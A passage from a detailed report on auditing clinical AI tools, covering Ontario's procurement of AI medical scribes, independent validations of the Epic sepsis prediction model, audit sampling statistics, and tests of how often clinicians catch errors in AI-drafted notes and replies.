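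These documents are still worth having, because a leak of recorded consultations would be serious. The audit describes a case from September 2024, before the list existed, in which a former staff member's unapproved transcription tool recorded a discussion of patients at a hospital and automatically sent the notes to current and former staff.

Supply Ontario's evaluators checked whether the SOC 2 reports arrived on time and whether the outside firm had noted exceptions, but not whether the reports covered the controls one would expect for AI. Anyone who receives a SOC 2 report should read it closely, especially its scope and the list it usually includes of controls that the vendor assumes its customers operate. A vendor can leave its own suppliers out of the scope, and for a scribe that may include the company that runs the language model. If "a clinician reviews every note" is on the list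 of customer controls, the vendor is relying on the hospital to ensure the notes are accurate while the hospital relies on the vendor's certificate.

### The minister's reply and the doctors' replies

Stephen Crawford, the minister responsible for Supply Ontario's work, said that the errors had arisen only in testing. He told reporters that these scribes were "not actually in operational use with doctors", according to CHCH's *Ontario auditor general finds problems with medical AI transcription tool*. He also stressed that doctors make any final decisions on prescribing, according to CP24's *Ontario AI used to take notes in medical appointments ‘hallucinated’ in testing* (2026).

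Crawford was right that the audit contains no evidence of harm to a patient, or even of an error that got past a doctor into a record. But the province went on to approve the vendors whose notes contained the errors, and such tests are meant to predict how a product will behave in use. The products were plainly in use, since Crawford said in the same remarks that doctors using scribes were saving five to seven hours a week. Spence had encountered one at her own doctor's office and had asked the doctor to check the transcript.

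Supporters of the scribes made a better objection, that the audit concerned scribes from 2024 and did not comment on current use. Will Falk, a consultant who has written on AI in Canadian health care, said this to Canadian Healthcare Technology in *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026). Henry Li, an emergency physician who helped develop a scribe in Alberta, made the same point to Glauser in *AI Scribes Move Quickly Into Canadian Care Settings*.

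They are very probably right that today's scribes are better, since language models have improved a lot since 2024. But neither cited a new test of the approved products, and doctors' experience is mixed. Ian Pun, a family physician who built his own scribe, said it doesn't hallucinate. Nihal Haque, a geriatrician, found his scribe highly accurate but had corrected a note stating that a patient who had two drinks a week abstained from alcohol. Haque's account covers only the errors he noticed.

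The Auditor General described OntarioMD's guidance on reviewing notes, although physicians also complained to Glauser that the audit had ignored the duty to review each note. The Auditor General added that the scribes had no feature requiring doctors to confirm their review, and recommended one. Like any sign-off, this confirmation would not show that the review catches errors.

Danyaal Raza and Sheryl Spithoff, two family doctors who use AI scribes, argued in Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons* that headlines about invented content had missed the main finding. They thought the bigger problem was Supply Ontario's reliance on what vendors wrote about themselves. They want independent verification before the province makes a much larger purchase, a single records system for all of primary care. They also pointed to the news that an approved vendor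 had used fake testimonials. *Medical transcription tool approved by Ontario linked to AI-generated news website* (Vescera, 2026) had reported that the website of one approved scribe, ADGScribe, carried praise from doctors who appear not to exist.

Raza and Spithoff's criticism fits the security documents exactly, because Supply Ontario had little except the vendors' declarations. On accuracy, the agency had independent evidence from clinicians on its own evaluation panel, but it designed its scoring so that this evidence could hardly affect the result. An auditor would report these as separate weaknesses, because collecting more documents would fix only the first.

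Others have given up on controls and would leave the matter to patients. *Patients should say no to AI “scribes” in Canadian health care* (Pettigrew and Longhurst, 4 December 2026) urges patients to refuse the tools. Refusing protects a patient from a scribe's errors but does not make other patients' notes more accurate. It can also be difficult. The C.D. Howe Institute's *Scaling Up* (2026) reports that a participant at a June 2026 meeting described a physician who would not see a patient who had refused a scribe.

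### What has happened since

Supply Ontario agreed with most of the recommendations, to varying degrees. It has added a requirement for a yearly SOC 2 Type 2 report to all current scribe contracts, and it will require vendors in future competitions to submit bias test results. It will "consider" live demonstrations and work with vendors to determine whether mandatory confirmation of review is feasible.

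The Auditor General recommended that Supply Ontario review standards from other jurisdictions, after pointing to England, where the health service tells hospitals to use only scribes registered as medical devices and requires vendors to meet clinical requirements on accuracy. Supply Ontario instead said it would review guidelines from Ontario's own privacy commissioner, who had published a checklist on scribes in January 2026, according to the law firm Torkin Manes' *Responsible Use of AI Scribes in the Health Care Sector*.

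Nobody has committed to testing the approved scribes again. The Auditor General did not recommend it, since her recommendations on accuracy concern future purchases and the confirmation feature. Supply Ontario's *Tender-20123* listed 18 vendors in December 2025 and 29 by July 2026, including all of the earlier 18. The agency reopened the competition in January to add vendors, but it barred those already on the list from applying (Supply Ontario, 2026), so that round gave it no occasion to retest them.

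The Auditor General's office follows up on its recommendations after two years and again after five, so the first follow-up is due around May 2028. The scribe arrangement expires on 27 April 2028 unless the province extends it.

A national programme suggests that a stricter process is workable. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded body, paid for scribe licences for up to 10,000 primary care clinicians, and an advisory group took part in vendor testing and live demonstrations. More than 10,000 clinicians registered within two weeks, according to the C.D. Howe Institute, so the extra checks did not put people off. Infoway presented results on clinicians' experience, with roughly 90% rating the tool as valuable, but did not include an error rate for the notes.

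### Asking for the purchaser's test results

A hospital's auditors could repeat the most productive part of this audit in a few days. They need the purchase file, whether the hospital or a provincial agency ran the competition. They should ask for the evaluators' written comments as well as the scores, because an accuracy score of 12 out of 20 doesn't show that the tool lost points for getting a drug wrong. Then they can check how the errors affected the decision, who accepted them, and whether doctors now use the version the evaluators tested. If they don't, the auditors can turn Falk's objection into a finding that the hospital has no current evidence about its scribe.

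If the file contains no test, or only one as weak as Ontario's, a better test would take little time. Running two new recordings through the scribe of each of the 29 listed vendors would produce 58 notes. At 20 minutes a note, one clinician could mark them in under 20 hours, and the province would learn whether scribes still make the errors they made in 2024. The recordings would have to be new because the original vendors have had the old ones, and an evaluator should watch the scribes produce the notes.

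### Contract rights to logs and update notices

A hospital can test an outside product continuously only if its contract with the vendor allows this. COSO advises customers to plan for vendors' changes, and Canadian professional bodies have turned similar advice into questions for doctors. The Canadian Medical Protective Association (CMPA), which provides doctors with legal help, suggests asking whether the vendor has disclosed the populations and settings in which it validated the scribe, the scribe's known limitations, and the vendor's plan for monitoring performance. CMPA's *AI Scribes* (2023, revised December 2025) also warns against clauses that shift all the risk onto the physician.

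The right to inspect logs is harder to get because privacy rules limit what vendors keep. Under Supply Ontario's criteria, vendors must store security logs for the long term for auditing, and must warn users when part of a conversation has not been processed. But the scribe should also destroy its summary notes once the clinician has uploaded the final one. The Ontario Medical Association's *AI Scribe Guidance Tips* recommends that vendors delete recordings and transcripts within 30 days at most. Both deletion rules protect patients, but an auditor who examines March's notes in November will find only the signed versions.

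To keep a monthly random sample of recordings with patients' consent, the hospital therefore needs a contract clause requiring the vendor to export those recordings, with the draft notes and model versions, before the deletion date. The auditors would check that the sample is random and that the vendor did not choose it.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner recommends that clinics require vendors to get permission before updating the software. OIPC BC's *PIPA and AI scribes* gives the example of an update that turns a transcription tool into one that recommends diagnoses and treatments. The guide is for private clinics and is about personal information, so it strongly recommends a right to reject an update only when the update changes how the vendor handles that information. A hospital needs wider wording because a vendor can replace the language model behind a scribe without changing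 the privacy terms, and the new model may confuse hydroxyzine with hydralazine.

A vendor with thousands of customers may refuse to keep an old version running for one of them. A more realistic clause would require the vendor to give notice, say 30 days, before changing the model, and to give the hospital access to the new version during that time. The hospital would keep ten recorded practice visits with known correct notes, run them on the new version and have a clinician mark the results. This would take an afternoon.

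A single hospital may struggle to get such terms, but a province would not. Supply Ontario gave up to 53 points to vendors that accepted its standard contract without changes, and the approved vendors averaged 47. Most of them would probably have accepted a clause on model changes and monthly samples if the agency had included one.

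## The Epic sepsis model and what it takes to test a prediction tool

Ontario's evaluators judged each scribe on two recordings. Researchers have tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which estimates a patient's risk of developing sepsis, against the outcomes of hundreds of thousands of hospital stays. Their studies show what testing a clinical tool's performance involves and how much the result can change when one assumption changes.

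### How an alert reaches staff

Sepsis plays a part in about a third of US hospital deaths. Early treatment saves lives, but the first symptoms are vague. Epic Systems, which sells electronic medical records software, released a sepsis prediction model in 2018 to warn staff sooner. The model uses data already in the record, such as laboratory results and medication, to recalculate a score from 0 to 100 every 15 or 20 minutes. A higher score means a higher risk, though a score of 60 does not mean a 60% chance of sepsis.

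Each hospital decides which score triggers an alert. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024) report in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* that two county emergency departments in Houston set the threshold at 6, as Epic recommended. The alert was a pop-up that interrupted doctors and nurses, but it appeared only when one of them opened the patient's chart, so staff could learn that a score had passed 6 hours after it happened.

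### The 2021 Michigan study

Hundreds of hospitals were already using the model in June 2021, when a University of Michigan team published what it described as the first independent validation. The researchers studied 38,455 stays at the university's hospital from December 2018 to October 2019, according to HealthDay's *Clinical Benefit of Epic Sepsis Model in Question* (2021). They compared the model's scores with records of which patients had developed sepsis, which occurred in 7% of the stays. Michigan also used a threshold of 6.

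At that setting, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis (its sensitivity), according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Only 12% of the alerts were right, so staff would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model still did better than flagging 18% of stays at random, which would have caught 18% of the sepsis cases, with 7% of the alerts right.

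The researchers also calculated the area under the curve (AUC), which measures how well the scores rank patients. It is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. Epic's documents gave 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan team found 0.63.

In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explained the gap. Epic had identified sepsis cases from billing codes, which staff use differently from one hospital to another. It had also dated the onset of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and left out scores that came too late to help. Singh didn't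 think Epic had miscalculated, but he thought its definition was of little use to hospitals or patients.

Other hospitals got similar results on average. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and reported an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. Malcom, in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, reports that the model did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients.

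### Epic's reply

According to Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic objected that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, which would suit a rapid response team trying to catch as many cases as possible but would not suit ordinary doctors and nurses. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would also have caught fewer than 33% of cases, and the AUC would still have been 0.63 because it is calculated across all thresholds. Michigan's threshold was also within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested.

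Epic's stronger argument was that the model, used in real time, would probably have identified 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. The Michigan team appears to have counted the same people, since it reported that 7% of the sepsis patients were missed by a clinician but flagged by the model. Staff would have received nearly 40 alerts for each such patient. A hospital could reasonably decide that the benefit justified the alerts, particularly if a nurse could dismiss a false alarm in two minutes. Statistics could not settle that question for Epic, the Michigan team or an auditor.

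Epic also denied that the model was secret, saying that customers could see its formula, inputs and accuracy measurements. Auditors at a hospital whose scribe vendor deletes the drafts have little to test, but Michigan already had the sepsis model's scores in its own records.

### Predictions that followed the doctors

A sepsis warning is useful only if staff don't already suspect sepsis. To find out how often warnings met that condition, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, used 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020. They calculated the model's performance three times, discarding more of the late scores each time.

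| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Share of alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only scores from before a clinician ordered a relevant test or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The model, the patients and the hospital were the same in all three rows. In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered a blood culture, a lactate test, antibiotics or fluids before the patient met the criteria. The original model used antibiotics as an input, so a doctor who suspected sepsis and prescribed them could raise the patient's score. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) reports that Jenna Wiens, who led the research, suspected that some of the data reflected clinicians' suspicions.

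The bottom row may understate the model's performance. Doctors order lactate tests and fluids for other reasons too, so the cut-off could have excluded some warnings that came before they suspected sepsis. The model also had less data so early in a stay. But the Houston study, which did not rely on this cut-off, also suggests that the model gives little early warning. Among patients who had both sepsis and an alert, half of the alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

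Some of the Houston researchers work at UTHealth Houston's medical school, so the university had people who knew how to test a prediction model. Its auditors reviewed AI governance in 2026 without measuring any system's accuracy. They may not have had the authority to audit this model, because the two emergency departments belong to a separate county system.

In Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds*, an Epic spokesperson responded to the 2024 study by pointing to organisations that had published good results for patients. One before-and-after study found 44% lower odds of death in hospital from sepsis once alerts began. But its researchers identified cases from billing codes, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will find milder cases, which lowers the death rate even if care doesn't improve. A randomised test is more convincing. AJMC's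 *Using AI to Improve Sepsis-Related Outcomes by Focusing Less on Tech* describes one that assigned about 600 patients to one of two groups over five months to test Epic's warning system. Such a trial measures the combined effect of the alert and the staff's response, which is what a hospital cares about.

### The revised model

Epic released a new version in 2022, which hospitals can tune to their own patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) found that it beat the original at all four health systems where it was tested. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) report silent tests, in which the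 software calculated scores without showing them to staff.

| | Wong and colleagues | Dutta and colleagues | Tuttle and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Where | Four US health systems | Mass General Brigham | Tufts Medicine |
| Stays or visits | 227,091 | 198,494 | 31,951 |
| Model | Tuned locally, live | Trained locally, silent | Not tuned, silent |
| AUC | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.86 |
| Sensitivity at the chosen threshold | 60% | 82% | 62% |
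| Share of alerts that were right | 13% to 26% | 11% | 14.5% |

These results are much better than the original model's, and most of the advantage remains when the researchers exclude scores from after clinicians acted. In Wong and colleagues' study, the AUC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90. Dutta and colleagues reported no significant loss, although in their own figures the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they used only scores from before the first lactate order. In August 2025 Epic told Wong and colleagues that 95 health care organisations used the new version and more than 100 still used the original. An auditor should therefore first ask which version the hospital uses.

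Most of the new model's alerts are still false. Dutta and colleagues found that, at every threshold, fewer than half were correct. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that about 60% of alerts should be correct to keep staff paying attention.

The same score also means different things at different hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, needed 37. Epic advises ignoring scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, and counting them as missed would lower sensitivity from 60% to about 42%. No model could have given them much warning, but a board that hears "60%" should know that the figure excludes them.

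Tuttle and colleagues showed how much the test method alone can change the result. The AUC of 0.86 comes from using only the highest score from each stay. When they instead tested every hour whether the model could predict sepsis within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for each true one. Doctors receive alerts one at a time, so the hourly figures are closer to their experience.

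Hospitals often mute a patient's alerts for some hours after the first, and Wong and colleagues recommend this to reduce the alert load. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated eight hours of muting, the AUC fell to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later correct alerts. The two groups used different methods and versions of the model, so a hospital would have to test its muting rule on its own data.

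Physicians and data scientists did all this work. None of it came from an internal audit unit.

### Why 25 or 60 items are not enough

Auditors testing a control that people carry out many times a day commonly check a sample of about 25 to 60 items and hope to find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance that *n* random items contain no errors is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for *p* gives the highest error rate consistent with a clean sample at 95% confidence, which is about 11% for 25 items and about 5% for 60. Those rates may be acceptable when the error is a missing signature on an expense claim.

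Auditors won't get an error-free sample from a prediction model. In a sample of 25 alerts from Michigan's 2018–2019 data, about 22 would have been false, and staff would have regarded that as normal. A sample of alerts also leaves out the patients the model missed, because they had no alerts.

Suppose instead that the auditors pick 60 admissions at random from a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, which would give them about four cases. If the model flagged two of the four, its estimated sensitivity would be 50%, but its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%. Even a model with a true sensitivity of 33% would catch three or four out of four about one time in nine, and the auditors would report that it worked well.

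The auditors need about 1,430 admissions to get 100 sepsis cases. If the model caught 65 of the 100, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would be roughly 55% to 74%, which is narrow enough to reject a vendor's claim of 85% but not to tell 60% from 70%. Reading 1,430 charts at 20 minutes each would take nearly 480 hours. Drawing 100 patients from the hospital's list of sepsis cases would be quicker and just as precise if the list is right, but it would not measure false alarms.

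Auditors can test the model on every patient because a computer has already scored them all. A hospital with 20,000 admissions a year and 1,400 sepsis cases can compare scores with outcomes for every admission, which narrows the confidence interval around a sensitivity of 65% to about 2.5 percentage points on either side. The auditors need a sample only to check whether the hospital's list of sepsis cases is correct.

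### Who decides which patients had sepsis

No single test establishes that a patient has sepsis, so researchers apply a written definition to the electronic record. Several definitions are in use, and Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same 198,494 visits.

| Definition | Main use | Sepsis cases found | AUC | Share of alerts that were right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sepsis-3 | Research, and the training of this model | 5,832 | 0.89 | 11% |
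| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 3,881 | 0.85 | 6% |
| SEP-1 | Reporting of US hospitals' quality | 2,366 | 0.94 | 7% |

The highest number of cases is about two and a half times the lowest. A vendor could quote the 0.94 and a critic the 6%, and both would be accurate. Clinicians should choose the definition that fits the hospital's purpose, and do so before anyone sees the results. If managers bought the model to improve quality scores, SEP-1 is the natural criterion.

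Sepsis-3 has a further weakness, which Wong and colleagues acknowledge. It counts patients only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics, so it leaves out people whose sepsis everybody overlooked, the patients an early warning would help most.

### When the alert changes the answer

Testing becomes harder once doctors act on the alerts. Suppose 100 patients would get seriously worse without early treatment, and the model flags 60 of them. Doctors treat those 60 early and prevent 30 from getting worse. The records then show 70 patients who got worse, 30 of whom the model had flagged. Its measured sensitivity has dropped from 60% to 43% only because the early treatment worked. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, demonstrated this effect in simulations and warned that it could lead hospitals to abandon models that work.

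With sepsis, the bias can also favor the model. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a dehydrated patient with poor kidney function. Under Sepsis-3, those orders can cause the patient to be counted as a sepsis case, which makes the alert look correct. Wong and colleagues thought this might have inflated their results, although the sepsis rate at their sites did not change after the new model went live.

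A change in the AUC after launch is therefore ambiguous. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* argues that a fall in the AUC can be a good sign and a steady one can hide harm. For instance, if doctors withhold treatment from patients predicted to die, the deaths will confirm the predictions.

The cleanest remedy is a silent run before launch. After launch, a hospital could withhold alerts for a few randomly chosen patients, but once staff depend on the alerts, withholding them raises an ethical problem. Ansari and colleagues propose estimating statistically what would have happened without the alerts. Their method so far handles only one prediction per patient, so it doesn't fit a model that produces a score every 15 minutes. Auditors can still use one of their results. If the model influences care only through its alerts, treatment doesn't distort the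 rate of sepsis among patients who never had an alert, so a rise in that rate is a warning sign that early treatment can't explain.

### Drift and differences between patients

Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022) describes an analysis by the news outlet STAT that found the original model's performance fell over the years as diagnostic coding and the mix of patients changed. The original model did worse at hospitals with many cancer patients, so a hospital that opens a cancer ward should expect the model's performance to fall.

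Dutta and colleagues recalculated performance every week for 24 weeks and found no drift. They had about 240 sepsis cases a week. The hospital with 20,000 admissions has about 27, so its weekly sensitivity figure could swing by 18 points either way through chance alone. Quarterly figures, with 350 cases each, would be accurate to about 5 points. Between quarterly calculations, the hospital can watch the share of patients who trigger an alert, which it can measure without knowing who had sepsis. If that share jumps from 23% to 35% in a week, somebody should find out why.

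*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests control charts, a method from manufacturing that plots a measure over time and marks values outside the expected range. It warns that for some models the true outcome isn't known for months. Sepsis usually becomes apparent within days, so it suits this method well. The hospital also has to decide in advance how much drift is too much. *SMART*, a template for documenting clinical AI, gives an example with a quarterly review and a new validation if the AUC falls below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence changes by more than 10%.

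A model can also perform well on average but badly for some patients. At Tufts, with one threshold for everyone, the new model caught 67% of sepsis cases in patients over 69 but only 35% in those under 34. The younger group had only 54 cases, so the true figure could be anywhere from 24% to 49%, but even 49% is well below the figure for the oldest patients. For older patients, the problem was false alarms, as the model flagged about a third of those who did not have sepsis.

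Judged by AUC, the model instead looks better for the youngest patients (0.87) than for the oldest (0.75). AUC measures how well the model ranks patients within each group, regardless of the hospital's alert threshold, and young patients rarely score high enough to trigger an alert. Wong and colleagues compared AUCs across groups and found no major disparities beyond those expected from how common sepsis was in each. An auditor should also ask for each group's sensitivity and false alarms at the threshold in use. Small groups will need several years of data. At the sepsis rate seen at Tufts, it would take about 14,000 admissions of patients under 34 to find 100 cases.

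### An audit that an internal team could run

Staff at UC San Diego Health, where Singh is now chief health AI officer, review all AI-based decision support locally before launch and monitor it afterwards, according to Longhurst in *Healthcare AI*. The health system's AI committee has members for AI methods, quality and patient safety, and advisers on compliance and risk, but Singh lists no one from internal audit in *Contemporary Challenges with AI in Healthcare*. Auditors are therefore free to check the committee's work. They could ask for the review and latest monitoring figures for every live tool, then choose one tool and redo its validation.

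Suppose they choose the sepsis model at the hospital with 20,000 admissions. The data science team has reported that the model has a sensitivity of 65% and that 20% of its alerts are correct. Simply rerunning the team's analysis would keep its assumptions, so the steps below also change some of them.

1. **Settle the criteria.** The auditors collect the hospital's definition of sepsis, its lowest acceptable sensitivity and the number of alerts it will tolerate, along with the names of the clinicians who approved them. If any of these are missing, clinicians should write them before the work continues.
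2. **Confirm what is running.** IT staff open the live settings while an auditor records the model version, threshold, muting period and wards, and the date of each change.
3. **Get all the data.** An analyst extracts every adult admission in the period, with the time of each score, each alert that staff saw, and each order for cultures, lactate, antibiotics or fluids. The auditors compare the number of admissions with the billing system and trace 25 patients back to their charts. A sample of 25 is reasonable here, because it only has to show whether the extract copied the record faithfully.
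4. **Repeat the team's calculation.** An analyst who did not do the original work follows the written method and should arrive at the same numbers of cases, alerts and hits.
5. **Repeat it under stricter rules.** The analyst discards scores from after clinicians first acted, puts back the patients whom the team excluded, tries a second definition of sepsis, and counts alerts as staff received them, with muting.
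6. **Check the sepsis labels.** Two clinicians separately read a sample of charts without seeing the scores or each other's answers.
7. **Break down the results.** The analyst reports sensitivity and false alarms by age, sex, race, ward and quarter, with the number of cases beside each figure.
8. **Follow alerts to the bedside.** For 60 alerts, the auditors find out who saw the warning, how quickly somebody assessed the patient and what that person did. This tests the staff's response, so an ordinary audit sample is suitable.

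The label check is the easiest step to get wrong. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records. If they drew them from all visits, only about one would have been a sepsis case, too few to show much about whether the sepsis labels were right. Auditors should choose charts by group, for example 40 from patients labelled as septic, 40 from patients who had an alert but no label, and 40 from patients who had neither.

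The 40 charts in the last group represent about 15,000 admissions at this hospital. If one chart shows sepsis, the model and the label may both have missed about 370 further cases, and the sensitivity would fall from 65% to about 51%. One chart is weak evidence for such a large correction, so the auditors would then have to read several hundred more from that group.

Each clinician reviews 120 charts at 20 minutes per chart, which takes 40 hours, plus time to settle disagreements. The analyst might need two to four weeks, mostly to turn a definition of sepsis into database queries. A statistician should check the intervals. The auditors don't have to write code, but they must choose the charts and decide which assumptions to change, because otherwise the data science team would be checking its own work. The analyst could come from a university research group instead of the data science team.

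Many hospitals have no validation for their auditors to repeat. In that case, the auditors can recommend a silent run of several months, like the one at Mass General Brigham. If the alerts are already live and staff rely on them, the hospital can still calculate last year's performance figures from the stored scores, as long as it warns the board that treatment may have raised or lowered those figures.

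## Clinicians' review of AI drafts as a control

Doctors decide what to do about sepsis alerts and sign the notes that AI scribes draft. Hospitals often present this human step as the main safeguard. The California Hospital Association's *Responsible AI Use Is the Foundation of California’s Health Care Future* says that physicians "must review and sign every AI-drafted note" and that nurses must validate AI-written shift summaries. Officials in Ontario and at VA pointed to the same step when auditors criticised their tools.

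Clinicians who sign a note are responsible for its mistakes, whether or not AI wrote it, according to the experts interviewed in *Why AI scribes are a malpractice risk, according to experts* (Brady, 2026). That gives them a reason to read drafts carefully, but a board cannot tell from this how many errors they catch.

### Stating the control so that someone can test it

"Review and sign" is too vague to audit because nobody has defined "review". A testable version might require the clinician who saw the patient to compare the draft with what happened in the visit, correct every error or omission that could affect care, and sign the draft before it enters the record.

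The control requires the doctor to compare the AI draft with the visit, which is a different task from reading a fluent note to see whether it makes sense. Most doctors have only their memory of the visit to check it against.

When a visit goes through an interpreter, even a careful doctor may be unable to catch errors in the draft from memory. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* reports a test of two scribes on simulated visits containing 20 interpreting mistakes, of which 11 ended up in one vendor's notes and 12 in the other's. Of the 10 mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, the scribes carried over 8 and 10 respectively. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language heard the same wrong English, so the note matches the doctor's memory. In an auditor's terms, the design of the review control is ineffective for these visits, however conscientiously doctors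 carry it out. The hospital needs another control, such as having a bilingual clinician check a sample of the recordings.

### Signatures, minutes and edits

Auditors would normally inspect the signature, the time the note was open and the log of edits.

If internal auditors pick 60 AI drafts at random and find that doctors signed all 60, they have evidence that the signing step occurred but not that anyone read the drafts.

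Auditors can use the time between opening and signing a note to show that a doctor did not read it, but not to show that the doctor did. Most people need well over a minute to read 400 words, so a doctor who signed a 400-word note eight seconds after opening it did not read it. If the note stayed open for four minutes, the doctor may have read it carefully or may have been interrupted by a phone call.

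The edit log is better evidence. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies to patients' messages, and the live pilots among them found a "near-universal need for clinician edits before sending". So doctors in those pilots were not simply clicking "send". But the drafts were generally longer than what clinicians write themselves, and many of the edits may have been cuts. Auditors can find out by comparing 60 drafts with their signed versions and sorting the changes into corrected facts, facts the draft had left out, and matters of style. This would show which errors doctors caught, but the main difficulty is that the log has no record of the errors they missed.

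The log may also come from the vendor. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* describes a pilot in which 31 physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and the vendor reported how much of the text they had edited. An auditor should recalculate such a figure on a sample of drafts before using it.

### Twenty doctors and four bad drafts

A planted-error test can show what reviewers miss, and Biro and colleagues ran one in a 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine*. They gave 20 primary care doctors, from 13 sites in one hospital system in the Baltimore–Washington area, 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply. Four of the replies contained errors. The researchers checked whether the doctors removed the errors before "sending" the replies.

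In PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the average doctor missed two thirds of the faulty AI drafts. Of the 20 doctors, at most seven caught any given faulty draft, and only one fixed all four.

In a survey, 90% of the same doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy, and 75% agreed that they were safe to use. An auditor who had relied on interviews would have been reassured.

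The study is small, and its four errors are a bigger limit than its 20 doctors, since a different four might have been much easier or harder to spot. The doctors may have read less carefully than usual because no patient would act on the reply, or more carefully because researchers were watching. All of them worked from AI drafts, so the study gives no error rate for replies written unaided. Catch rates for errors in AI scribes' notes could well be higher, because a doctor who signs a note has usually just seen the patient, unlike a doctor who answers a message. They could also be lower, because more than a fifth of Biro's drafts were faulty, and a reviewer who meets errors that often has more reason to stay alert.

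### Where reviewers did better

Other experiments have produced better results, and *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) collects several of them for comparison with automated checkers.

| Reviewers | Task | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20 primary care doctors (Biro and colleagues) | Send replies based on AI drafts, some with planted errors | Caught about a third |
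| Clinicians with the source document beside them | Find information missing from a text | Found 50% |
| 12 radiologists | Spot missing words | Found 62% on average, from 42% to 92% |
| Two physicians | Decide whether a text contained a wrong fact | Right 69% and 81% of the time |

In the last row, the physicians also got credit for clearing texts that were fine, so the figure is not a catch rate. The radiologists had an easier job than most, since a sentence with a word missing often looks broken. Still, a reader who finds 92% of the gaps is a good control, so human review can work.

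The tasks are too different to rank. But the job in the lower three rows was to find errors, while Biro's doctors were answering messages, and that difference probably matters. Signing a note at the end of a clinic is much more like answering messages than looking for errors.

Fox and colleagues point out that the doctors in Biro's study caught omissions about as often as wrong facts, at a quarter to a third of each, even though one might expect omissions to be the hardest errors to see because there is nothing on the page to notice.

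Asking physicians about specific errors may help. In the pilot with 7,545 notes, physicians filled in a short survey on 356 of them, covering accidental omissions, accidental inclusions, hallucinations and bias. They reported accidental omissions in 18% of those notes, which counts only the omissions they noticed. Even so, a hospital could ask doctors the same questions about a random one in twenty notes, roughly the share surveyed in the pilot, and it would learn more from the answers than from a box labelled "I have reviewed this note".

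### Twelve out of twenty

Auditors at the hospital where doctors signed 60 of 60 drafts arrange a second test. Twenty doctors each review a draft with one planted error that could injure a patient, and 12 of them correct the error.

Doctors catch an estimated 60% of dangerous drafts, with a 95% interval of roughly 39% to 78%. They would therefore let roughly 22 to 61 of every 100 such drafts into the record.

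Whether that is acceptable depends on two other numbers. Suppose the hospital's clinicians will tolerate a dangerous error in 1% of signed notes, and the scribe makes one in 5% of its drafts. Review then has to catch at least 80% of them. The whole interval lies below 80%, so the auditors can report that the control is inadequate, and a sample of 20 was enough to show it. (If the scribe made a dangerous error in only 1% of drafts, the hospital would meet its limit with no review at all.)

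A small test is less useful for showing that a control works. If 17 of the 20 doctors had caught the error, the interval would have run from 64% to 95%, which is too wide to show whether doctors catch at least 80% of errors. Showing that would take a result of something like 90 out of 100, with an interval of 83% to 94%.

These intervals assume that the results are independent. If two doctors had each reviewed ten drafts, the auditors would have learned about only two people, so it is better to test many doctors with one or two errors each.

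### Running the test without risk to patients

Nobody should plant an error in a live record, even for an hour, because a nurse may read the note before the error is removed. The test should run in a separate copy of the system with invented patients. *A Secure User Interface for Preclinical Evaluation of AI* describes such an environment for AI-drafted messages, isolated from the live record.

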